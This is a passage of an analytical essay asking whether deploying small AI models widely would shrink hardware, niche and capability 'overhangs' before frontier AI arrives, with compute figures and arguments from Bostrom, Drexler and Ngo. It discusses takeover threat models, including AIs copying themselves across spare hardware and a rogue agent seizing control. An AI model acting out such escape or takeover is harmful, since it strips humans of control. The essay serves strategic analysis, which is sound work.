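# Does an overhang argument justify deploying small capable AI models widely before frontier capabilities arrive?

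## What is an overhang, and what does the argument claim?

In discussions of AI's future, an overhang is a stock of some resource that has grown well beyond current use and that a new system could quickly use. The resource is usually computing hardware. If the world already has far more chips than the first powerful AI system needs, thousands of copies of that system can be running soon after it is built, which leaves everyone else little time to react. This worry dates back to at least 2010.

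The idea of an overhang has led to a proposal to deploy small, cheap, capable AI models early and in very large numbers. The argument is that these models will occupy some of the chips, take over some of the tasks and give institutions practice in living with AI. When a much stronger system arrives, it will then have fewer idle resources to use, and its builders will have less to gain by racing. Whether this follows depends on the kind of overhang, because the word has had several meanings.

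### Training, running and takeoff

Developers train a model by passing a very large body of text or other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers bit by bit until the program predicts the data well. Training takes weeks or months on clusters of specialised chips, and developers pay for it before the model brings in any revenue. Chips, data centres and the electricity to run them are together called "compute". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how fast AI companies should move, cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

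Inference is running a finished model to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. Running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did, but each additional copy needs its own compute, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on the chips available. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same economic model, divides a company's chips among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A chip that is serving customers can't train a model at the same time, but its owner can move it to training. Chips can also be moved from training to inference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the end of a big training run frees a great deal of hardware, which can then run large numbers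 of copies of the new model.

A small capable model is good enough for much paid work and cheap enough to run in very large numbers or on ordinary hardware such as an office computer. It is much less capable than frontier models, which are the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Small capable models appear because the price of a given level of performance keeps dropping. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this drop to hardware innovation, which makes compute cheaper, and to better algorithms, which get more performance from the same compute. Many companies can therefore afford to train a model that only a few could have afforded some years earlier.

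Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classes takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the book's fourth chapter. Gan considers a narrower period, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this period to last 18 months if nobody slows down.

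Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude by buying or borrowing more machines. In Gan's more explicit model, capability F rises at the rate φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is the company's total compute and x is the share used for research on stronger models. The term φ(F) grows with capability because better models help with the research. Gan assumes that ε is one half rather than measuring it, so four times the research compute gives twice the speed. Under that assumption, sudden access to a large reserve of compute would speed up a takeoff, but less than proportionally.

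### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' online reference page *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. If owners turn that hardware over to AI, there will probably be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. In the opposite case, the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

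The size of the effect can be measured by how many copies of a new system could run at once. This number is C/c, where C is the compute that owners could turn over to the system and c is the compute that one copy needs. If developers find the software early, one copy uses nearly all the compute they can afford, so C/c is close to one. If they find it ten years later, and the compute a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, the same budget can run 2⁵, or 32, copies from the start. A bigger budget or the use of other people's machines would allow more.

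Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, used the phrase in this sense when reporting on a talk he had just given with Carl Shulman. The talk, published in the conference proceedings as Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), challenged a popular forecast that processors matching the human brain will become cheap by about 2040 and that human-level AI will follow within a few decades. Shulman and Sandberg doubted that good software follows from good hardware. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Progress might depend on rare insights that come one after another, in which case ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a thousand do in ten.

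How abrupt the change is depends on whether hardware or software is the limit. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI uses nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. That leaves little for more copies, and later growth can go no faster than the supply of new machines. If software is the limit, hardware has kept improving long after it was good enough, so the first system can immediately run in many copies, or in faster or bigger versions. The change is therefore gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth arrival. He thought a sharp change would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and strong first-mover advantages would tempt developers to compromise on safety.

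Sandberg considered working to remove the software limits sooner, or developing brain emulation (the simulation of a human brain on a computer) first. He also considered institutions to limit arms races and a deliberate slowing of Moore's law, the long-running growth in chip performance. Wide deployment was not among his remedies. His reasoning supports inventing powerful AI earlier, and it would need further argument to support using weaker AI more widely.

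The idea spread under the name "computing overhang", which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives the overhang and self-improving AI as the two reasons why control could pass from humans to machines quite suddenly. In its overhang scenario, AIs copy themselves across the existing hardware until they outnumber people. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), lists three disadvantages of a larger overhang: less opportunity to respond during the transition, less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI can reach, and a better chance of success for small projects, which are less likely to be careful. Bostrom also saw a possible benefit, since a faster intelligence explosion makes it more likely that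 a single power ends up in charge and rivals do not fight over the outcome.

Readers of the book doubted that such a reserve would ever build up. One member of the reading group remarked that if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, a project would surely be using a lot of it well before its system reached human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* likewise objects that Bostrom's scenario needs researchers who are content to "leave money on the table". Someone in the group replied that a new system may be able to exploit resources its predecessors could not use at all, but conceded that the overhang would then no longer explain the jump in ability. The objection is a good one if an overhang means idle machines. It has less force against the AI Impacts definition, which covers any hardware that owners can divert, including machines now used for something else.

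Companies that have used up their reserve can also rebuild it over time. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a company that starts the takeoff period a year late has four times as much. It can follow the same research path at the same pace with one eighth of its compute, while a company that started on time would have needed half. This is why overhangs come up when someone proposes a pause in AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

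### One phrase, several meanings

By the 2020s, people used "compute overhang" so loosely that a forum post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, recommended dropping the term or defining it at every use. Its author had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. The post suggested instead that there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter proposed treating the periods before and after human-level AI separately. The question beforehand is whether someone might find the right algorithm while training runs are still well below the largest size attainable, and the question afterward is how much more intelligence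 a better design could get out of the compute that built the first human-level system.

Other writers use the term differently. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than older ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the phrase to mean an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI. The concern there is less about speed than about who can take part, since small or poorly funded teams might then build a superintelligent system.

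Whether deploying small models widely would reduce an overhang depends on which definition is used. Deployment doesn't reduce a stock of undiscovered algorithms; if anything, the revenue funds the search for them. It also wouldn't necessarily prevent a larger training run, because a company could move chips from serving customers to training. The case for early deployment is most direct when the overhang consists of machines that could run copies of a new system, as in the AI Impacts definition. "Hardware overhang" has that meaning from here on.

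### Unfilled niches and unused abilities

A niche overhang, unlike a hardware overhang, consists of tasks and positions that a stronger system could take over at once because no capable system holds them yet. For example, if clerks at most firms still check invoices by hand when a very strong model comes out, that model can move into the work everywhere within weeks and gain access to accounts and payments. If cheap models have been checking invoices for years, the new model has to displace them, within procedures that people have had time to fit with controls.

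The term is not well established in the literature, but Bostrom came close to the idea. He imagined that brain emulations might arrive before ordinary AI, creating two transitions. The second should be less explosive, according to *Superintelligence 27*, "because emulations are already many and fast relative to the new AI". Small models would take the place of the emulations. The comparison is loose, because Bostrom's emulations are as clever as people and think faster, whereas small models are far less capable than the systems that would follow them. Bostrom was also unsure that this sequence is safer overall, since the first transition has its own risks.

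A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI models can do and what people and organisations use them for. A law firm might pay for a model that can compare two hundred contracts and flag the odd clauses, while its lawyers use it to polish emails. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the term prominent in January 2026, but has used it in more than one sense. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts what AI systems can now do with the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* measures the gap by comparing typical users with the heaviest ones, and Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, describes a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Osborne's gap is inequality of access, which could disappear even if everyone used the models badly. OpenAI's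 estimates need care because it also sells the remedy, though people with other aims see the same gap. Tom Reed, summarising an interview about slowing frontier development, reports the view that society could spend years learning to use existing systems even if all new training stopped. There the gap is called a "product overhang", and the conclusion is that a pause would do the economy little harm.

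Capability overhang is the unused ability of existing models. It fits the general definition less neatly than the other two because people usually take up this ability slowly, by retraining staff and changing how work is done. Uptake becomes sudden when somebody finds a way to avoid these slow steps, such as a product that needs no retraining, or when a stronger system can use tools that people have neglected. Institutions that haven't practiced with today's models are also likely to cope worse with future ones, and early deployment is supposed to fix this lack of preparation.

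### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in hand, the case for early deployment comes to five premises and a conclusion.

1. When capability outruns use, unused hardware, unautomated tasks and unprepared institutions pile up.
2. The bigger the pile when a much stronger system arrives, the more sudden the change and the larger the prize for being first.
3. Wide use of small capable models shrinks the pile.
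4. It does so without enlarging the pile, or speeding up the frontier, by as much.
5. The gain outweighs the added misuse and racing.

Therefore, companies and governments should deploy small capable models widely and early.

The argument combines claims from several writers. Shulman and Sandberg supply premises 1 and 2 for hardware, and Bostrom develops them. For niches, the closest match to premise 2 is the online writer Roko's account of sudden transitions. OpenAI's case for broad access supports premise 3 for unused abilities. Premise 4 relies on a claim, made by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and later by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. None of these people has to accept the conclusion, and some would reject it.

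The argument also differs from a more aggressive one that Yudkowsky and Soares describe and reject. That argument calls for advancing AI as quickly as possible, so that the smartest systems always need nearly all the world's hardware and no breakthrough can release thousands of them at once. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that needs a large share of the world's compute might be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand faster ones. Part of their objection does not apply to deploying small models, because that does not require anyone to push the frontier. Their point about efficiency still applies, because a better algorithm cuts c, the compute that one copy needs, and C/c then rises sharply no matter how busy the chips already were.

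Premise 4 holds only if deployment has used up more of the overhang than it has added by the time the much stronger system arrives. Deployment adds to the overhang because customers' money pays for more chips and for research on stronger models, and that money may also make the stronger system arrive sooner. Evidence that small models are heavily used bears only on how much of the overhang deployment uses up. Someone could accept everything OpenAI has written about the benefits of access and still think that deployment adds more than it uses up.

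Premise 5 concerns harms unrelated to overhangs. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined a related policy, promptly publishing code and research. He expected it to speed the spread of current techniques, with mostly good effects in the short and medium term. But he feared that closer to the arrival of advanced AI, it could leave competitors so evenly matched that none could adopt a safety method that took time or reduced performance without falling behind. Releasing small finished models reveals less than publishing frontier methods, so his concern applies only partly here. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a policy that makes the transition smoother in one respect does so in every respect.

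The premises can also hold for one kind of overhang and fail for another. Premise 3 is shaky for hardware, because the owner of a data centre full of small models can reassign it overnight. The premise looks much stronger for a hospital that has spent three years reorganising its records around a small model, because the hospital keeps what its staff have learned when a better model comes out. Niches fall somewhere between. A task that a weak system already performs may be hard for a stronger one to take over, or it may be the easiest kind to take over, because the connections are already in place and the humans are gone.

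## Does running small models everywhere use up the spare hardware?

Owners of most AI hardware in 2026 can easily switch it to other work, and the number of chips is not fixed. This undermines premise 3 as applied to hardware, which assumes that a stronger system cannot use a chip that is busy running a small model.

### Counting the copies

Let C now stand for the world's whole stock of AI chips, s for the share of it that owners could switch to a new system soon after it appears, and k for the number of chips one copy needs. The number of copies that can run on arrival is then

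N = sC/k

Advocates of early deployment hope that s will fall. A lower s reduces N if C and k stay the same, but customers' spending tends to raise C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners could switch 90% of the chip stock to the new system if nobody had deployed small models widely. With C set to 1 and s at 0.9, sC is 0.90. Now suppose that wide deployment ties up chips in contracts and special equipment, which lowers s to 0.7, while the revenue pays for 30% more chips, which raises C to 1.3. Then sC is 0.91, so wide deployment hasn't helped, because the new system could run slightly more copies than it could without it.

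In this example the benefit disappears once deployment adds about 29% to the stock, because 0.9/0.7 is roughly 1.29. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace the stock grows by 29% in just over three months, so deployment would only have to bring chip purchases forward by that long to cancel a cut in s from 0.9 to 0.7.

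Keeping N steady despite that growth would be even harder. With k unchanged, s would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.35 in the first year and to 0.13 in the second.

### What could put chips out of reach

A long contract is the most obvious obstacle to switching. If a bank has rented ten thousand chips for three years to run a small model on its documents, the data centre's owner can't give them to someone else. But the bank can still change the model. When a much better one comes out, the bank will probably want to run it, or may let someone else have the chips for a high enough price.

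Even direct competitors make such deals. In 2026 the AI developer xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The share s therefore depends partly on what a buyer will pay. The owner of a very capable new system could offer a high price, so s is likely to be high in the cases people worry about.

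Chips inside phones are much harder to take over. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). No phone has room for that, so phone chips were never available to a large model. Adding phones worth 0.3 to the invented stock of 1 raises C to 1.3 and lowers s from 0.9 to 0.69, but sC is still 0.90. Small models on phones would reduce the overhang only if they led companies to buy fewer data-centre chips, or led factories to make fewer.

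Some data-centre chips are also poorly suited to large models because they have little memory or slow links to neighbouring chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and link speed as well as raw speed. If small models ran mostly on the weaker chips, there would be less hardware for a new system to take over. But weak chips make up a smaller share of total computing power than of the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon added about 250,000 of its Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in the first quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of 48,000 H100s. Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s in the same quarter. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, and companies use them to train and run models of every size.

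Switching such a chip to another model mostly means loading different parameters. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold 26 copies of a trillion-parameter model. A rack running small models could switch to a large one within a day without new equipment, though engineers might need longer to make it run efficiently.

National borders are a stronger barrier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. A Chinese developer could reach far less of that compute than an American one, whether or not anyone deployed small models.

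### Who is using the chips

A new system would start on its developer's own chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. Smaller AI companies, open-weight models, and systems for biology, robotics and image generation probably use some of the rest. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online, also use a large part. Third parties estimated that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between these systems and frontier AI. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers.

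One company would therefore need some time to rent or buy most of the stock before using it. But the leading companies' own share is growing. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

Outsiders know less about how each company divides its compute between training, research and serving users. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) assume that 20% of compute serves paying customers, a deliberately cautious figure for forecasting revenue. If that were the real share, companies could run small models on all the chips that serve customers and still have 80% of their compute for other uses.

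Some of the remaining compute runs models for the companies' own staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, has recently doubled roughly every month when valued at the prices customers pay. A stronger system could immediately take over this work on chips the company already controls.

### How fast the numbers are changing

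*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant.

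Capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing power. Li estimates that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and newer chips have improved in both.

Prices have changed even more. A September 2026 Epoch AI report, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year, faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a second.

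| Measure | Change in a year | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times higher | More chips and faster chips |
| Computing power of the whole stock | 2.6 times higher | More chips and faster chips |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times higher | The growth in computing power, plus better memory and links |
| Cost of a given test score | About 13 times lower | Cheaper hardware, better chips, better algorithms and smaller models |

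These figures overlap, so multiplying them counts some of the growth twice. The product of 2.5, 4.6 and 13 is about 150, but N does not rise 150-fold a year. The 4.6-fold growth already includes the growth in computing power, and dividing it by 2.6 leaves a factor of about 1.8 for better memory and links. Those improvements also make each answer cheaper, so they count again in the 13-fold fall.

The 13-fold figure also measures how quickly k falls for a fixed level of ability that AI has already reached, such as a certain score on a science test. For a new frontier model, developers can use the savings for a larger model or longer reasoning, so k for the newest system need not fall at all.

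### How many AI workers could run

Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents could run at once, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, for 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the memory would allow, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's most capable models, they got tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Working day and night, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

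On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The figures for the most capable models imply about 33 million to 170 million agents, assuming a full-time employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Each of those agents therefore uses as much hardware as 11 to 57 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Small models would need an enormous amount of work to fill the world's chips, and moving a customer's existing task from a large model to a small one frees chips.

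Li and Bye's total includes chips that manufacturers have not yet made, and construction delays could keep some of them out of use. Epoch AI has a separate estimate for hardware already sold, covering Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It estimates that these chips, running the trillion-parameter open-weight model Kimi K2.6, could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed that users find acceptable, the chips could produce between 14 million and 570 million streams of text at once.

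The range is wide because k depends on the length of the input. The high figure is for requests with 8,000 input tokens and the low figure is for requests with 128,000, which is closer to what a coding agent handles in a long session. The model has to store the whole input and reread it as it writes, so a long job takes up far more hardware than a short question.

The number of agents the hardware could run stays large even when s falls. If Li and Bye's range corresponds to s = 1, there is room for 30 million to 150 million agents at s = 0.9 and 23 million to 117 million at s = 0.7. If the next system needed a hundred times as much hardware per copy, there would still be room for more than 200,000 copies at s = 0.7.

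It is less clear whether so many copies would be dangerous. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel dramatically increases capability. If Naam is right, a hardware overhang is a smaller threat than it looks, and reducing it would be worth less, which doesn't help the case for early deployment.

### Deployment pays for more chips

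The best evidence that customers use up spare hardware is that hardware is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. If this continues, Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller and cheaper models, while the largest models are used for work that justifies their price, such as coding. Small models would then be widely used and few chips would be idle, much as premise 3 requires.

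A hardware shortage also gives companies a reason to build more. In January 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced plans to spend up to $56 billion that year on new capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. Anthropic's sales rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

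This record doesn't show how many chips the revenue from small models pays for. Anthropic grew mainly because customers wanted frontier models for coding and agents, and small models bring in less money per token. Kimi K2.6 is larger than many small models, yet it costs $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi's developer sells it at close to cost. Such sales leave little profit for research on stronger systems, but a price that covers costs also covers the chips, which will still be there when a stronger system arrives.

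Companies can also pay for hardware with money beyond their current revenue. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies are building partly for sales they expect later. Li and Bye calculate that the planned hardware would imply $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in yearly revenue, even if only a fifth of it served customers at current prices. If recent growth continued, the leading developers' yearly revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Successful deployment of small models could therefore add to the stock of hardware before the deployment earned much, by persuading investors that demand will come.

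Memory makers can't ship much more in the short run, so extra demand mainly raises prices and moves chips from one user to another. Over several years, higher prices pay for new factories and data centres. Deployment is therefore most likely to reduce the overhang if the stronger system arrives soon, before the extra chips do. Even then, the reduction comes only from chips that their owners can't switch to the stronger system. If deployment leads companies to buy ordinary data-centre chips that they wouldn't otherwise have bought, it increases the overhang.

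### Freed training hardware and better algorithms

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes points about freed training hardware and better algorithms that are also relevant to small models.

When a training run ends, the hardware it used can run a great many copies of the new system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 50 to train a new system, 20 for research and 30 to run small models for customers. If each copy of the new system needs a thousandth of a unit, the end of training makes room for 50,000 copies without taking any chips from customers. Doubling the number of customers wouldn't change this if the company bought new chips to serve them. There would be room for fewer copies if the company served them with chips taken from training, as some proposals to slow the frontier would require,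 but wide deployment doesn't by itself lead a company to do that.

The company might start another training run straight away, which would keep the 50 units busy. It would presumably choose whichever use was worth more. If the new system could do valuable research, running thousands of copies for a few months might well be the better choice, since they could help design the next run.

Better algorithms and chip designs lower k after the system has arrived. If these improvements make room for a thousand AIs in place of one, as Yudkowsky and Soares think they could, N rises a thousandfold. They also think intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects, which would make such a jump more likely. Cutting s from 0.9 to 0.7 would offset less than a quarter of that increase.

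Their evidence that k can fall so far is a comparison with the brain. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body runs on about 100 watts. This is a good reason to think that much more efficient AI is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how long people or machines would need to find it. New chip designs also have to be manufactured, so gains from them would come later than gains from algorithms.

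### How much warning a large first system gives

The best reply to both points is that people still get some warning if the first powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. Such a system would be expensive and rare, as in AI Impacts' alternative to an overhang, so outsiders would have time to study it and respond before cheaper versions appeared.

At the recent rate of decline, 13-fold a year, prices would take about 2.7 years to fall a thousandfold. If the new system sped up this progress tenfold, the same fall would take a little over three months. Three months is short, but much better than facing a thousand copies on the first day. This calculation is only illustrative, because the 13-fold figure reflects both cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and nobody knows how much a stronger system would speed up either.

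The reply works only if a single copy of the first system needs a significant fraction of the world's chips. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware expected by the end of 2027 could run tens of millions of copies of current frontier models, so the first system would have to be millions of times more demanding than those models. That could happen if developers found a way to turn huge amounts of computation into much better answers, but deploying small models does nothing to bring it about.

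Wide deployment could still provide a different kind of warning, because a developer that needed its customers' chips would have to end contracts, outbid other buyers or cut back its service, and people would notice. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has already reduced usage quotas at peak hours to manage demand, and a much larger cut would be hard to hide. But a developer could first use the chips it had trained the system on, so this warning might come only after many copies were running.

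## Do tasks already done by small models stay closed to stronger ones?

Owners can move chips from one model to another within a day, so filling the chips with small models does little to keep them from a stronger system. Tasks might be different, because if premise 3 holds for niches, it will be harder for a stronger system to take over work that small models already do, such as checking invoices.

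The small model is usually easy to replace, but the repairs and limits that people put in place while using it can outlast it.

### Why some takeovers are sudden

Premise 2, as applied to niches, draws on the online writer Roko's 2023 account of sudden transitions. Roko argues that once a new process can use a resource that has built up, it consumes the resource very fast. Roko compares this to a climber, who falls from an overhanging cliff but only rolls down a steep slope.

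Roko's main example is the Mongol conquest of much of Eurasia in the 1200s. The plains were full of people, horses and farmland, but taking them required several things at once, including stirrups, compound bows, mobile tactics, a desire for conquest and a willingness to absorb other peoples. The army also had to be large enough to grow, as a force of ten thousand mounted archers would be and a lone archer would not. Roko thinks horse archers did not develop gradually everywhere because the full set of changes was complicated and the first group to complete it could overrun the others before they caught up.

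Readers with some knowledge of the period objected that nomadic horse archers had often attacked their neighbours over many centuries, with mixed success. One reader thought that a few exceptionally good leaders made the difference in the 1200s, and that the Mongols lost their advantage when those leaders died. Another pointed out that the Huns and Turks had done much the same thing centuries before, so the weakness of farming states should have been obvious, even if nobody could have foreseen Genghis Khan. Roko replied that good leaders might have been the last missing ingredient. That is possible but hard to test, because almost any cause can count as the last ingredient after the event.

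Roko would prefer change to stay gradual because a slightly better weapon tends to spread to everyone, while a much better one can let its inventor defeat everyone else. People who are doing well under the present order should therefore want progress slow enough for each improvement to spread. Roko does not propose deploying small AI models to keep change gradual.

The examples even count against premise 3. The Mongols took land that was already in use, much of it worked by farmers for generations. More farmers would not have helped much, though the farmers might have done better with horse archers of their own. Roko also notes that humans and their farm animals now make up roughly 90% of the mass of land vertebrates, nearly all of which once belonged to other species. Those species were displaced even though they fully occupied their niches.

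### A world full of AI services

Stronger defenders are central to the work of the engineer K. Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". A service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. Developing AI is itself a collection of such tasks, so developers automate it piece by piece. In this future, services expand until they cover nearly everything people want done, at a level far above human ability.

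A general agent, meaning a single system that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself, would then arrive in a world where services already provide whatever it could offer. Drexler concludes that the practical incentives to build one are surprisingly weak. He still expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He also grants that good services would make building one easier.

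Drexler also thinks such an agent would have less of an advantage than people assume. Bostrom had used the word "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, at which one agent is substantially better than the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. An AI could be a far better hacker than anything that exists today and still have no superpower if everybody else's systems were about as good. Drexler therefore argues that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to takeover, even by superintelligent agents that do not share human values.

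In the preparation Drexler has in mind, superintelligent systems would design attacks and defences against each other in advance. People would then install security services with ample computing power, and keep up surveillance and physical enforcement afterwards. Small capable models could not do this work. Using one to answer a bank's emails for five years would not make a superintelligent hacker's abilities ordinary. Drexler also allows that steeply accelerating progress, driven by tools that one company keeps to itself, could open wide gaps between competitors. In that case, a newcomer might still have a superpower.

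In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander liked the idea that services could help people contain a rogue agent by spotting trouble early or planning a response. But he doubted that services could cover everything. For example, a system would have few past examples from which to learn to plan a defence against nuclear attack, and people approach such problems with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler answers that a system with such broad knowledge can still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train, and whether choosing what to read or examine next, as agents do, is part of thinking well. He expected eventual pressure to build agents if services are less effective.

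In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that services will probably replace people in most difficult mental work well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He disagreed about what happens next, because many tasks do not divide neatly into parts. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He also argued that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do, so if many services need similar abilities, it is probably more efficient to combine them in one system.

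Ngo expects competition to remove people from the process as well. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out. Someone may then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value, and Drexler acknowledges this danger. Ngo thinks unified agents would eventually overtake services because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves.

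Developments since 2019 support Ngo on shared abilities. The leading developers mostly built general models, and many small models can also translate, write code and answer letters. In 2026, a company therefore often fills a niche with a general model, instructions, and connections to its own software. It can replace the model and keep everything else.

### When early arrivals win in nature

When plants or microbes compete for the same place, ecologists call the influence of arrival order a priority effect. *Historical contingency in community assembly* (Fukami, 2015) divides the causes into two categories. In niche pre-emption, early arrivals take resources such as light and nutrients before others can. In niche modification, they change the place, as when fire-adapted plants drop dry litter that helps fires spread.

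Priority effects can be very large. *The exotic species Senecio inaequidens pays the price for arriving late* reports an experiment with an exotic plant found in European grasslands. The plant made up 96% of the above-ground mass when researchers sowed it before the native species, 40% when they sowed everything together, and less than 0.6% when they sowed it last.

In *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, Van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of 15 grassland species. They planted two seedlings in a pot, either together or three weeks apart, and weighed the plants after ten weeks. Late arrivals weighed on average 73% less than plants that arrived at the same time as their neighbour. *Germination speed modulates priority effects* points out that longer gaps make the effect stronger, because early arrivals have more time to take resources or change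 their surroundings.

This sounds encouraging for early deployment, but it depends on how well matched the competitors are. Fukami, Mordecai and Ostling (2016), in *A framework for priority effects*, compare two quantities. One is the difference in fitness between the species, which can be called f. The other is the strength of any process that makes whichever species is already common do even better, which can be called d. When two species need the same things, arrival order decides the winner roughly if

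d > f

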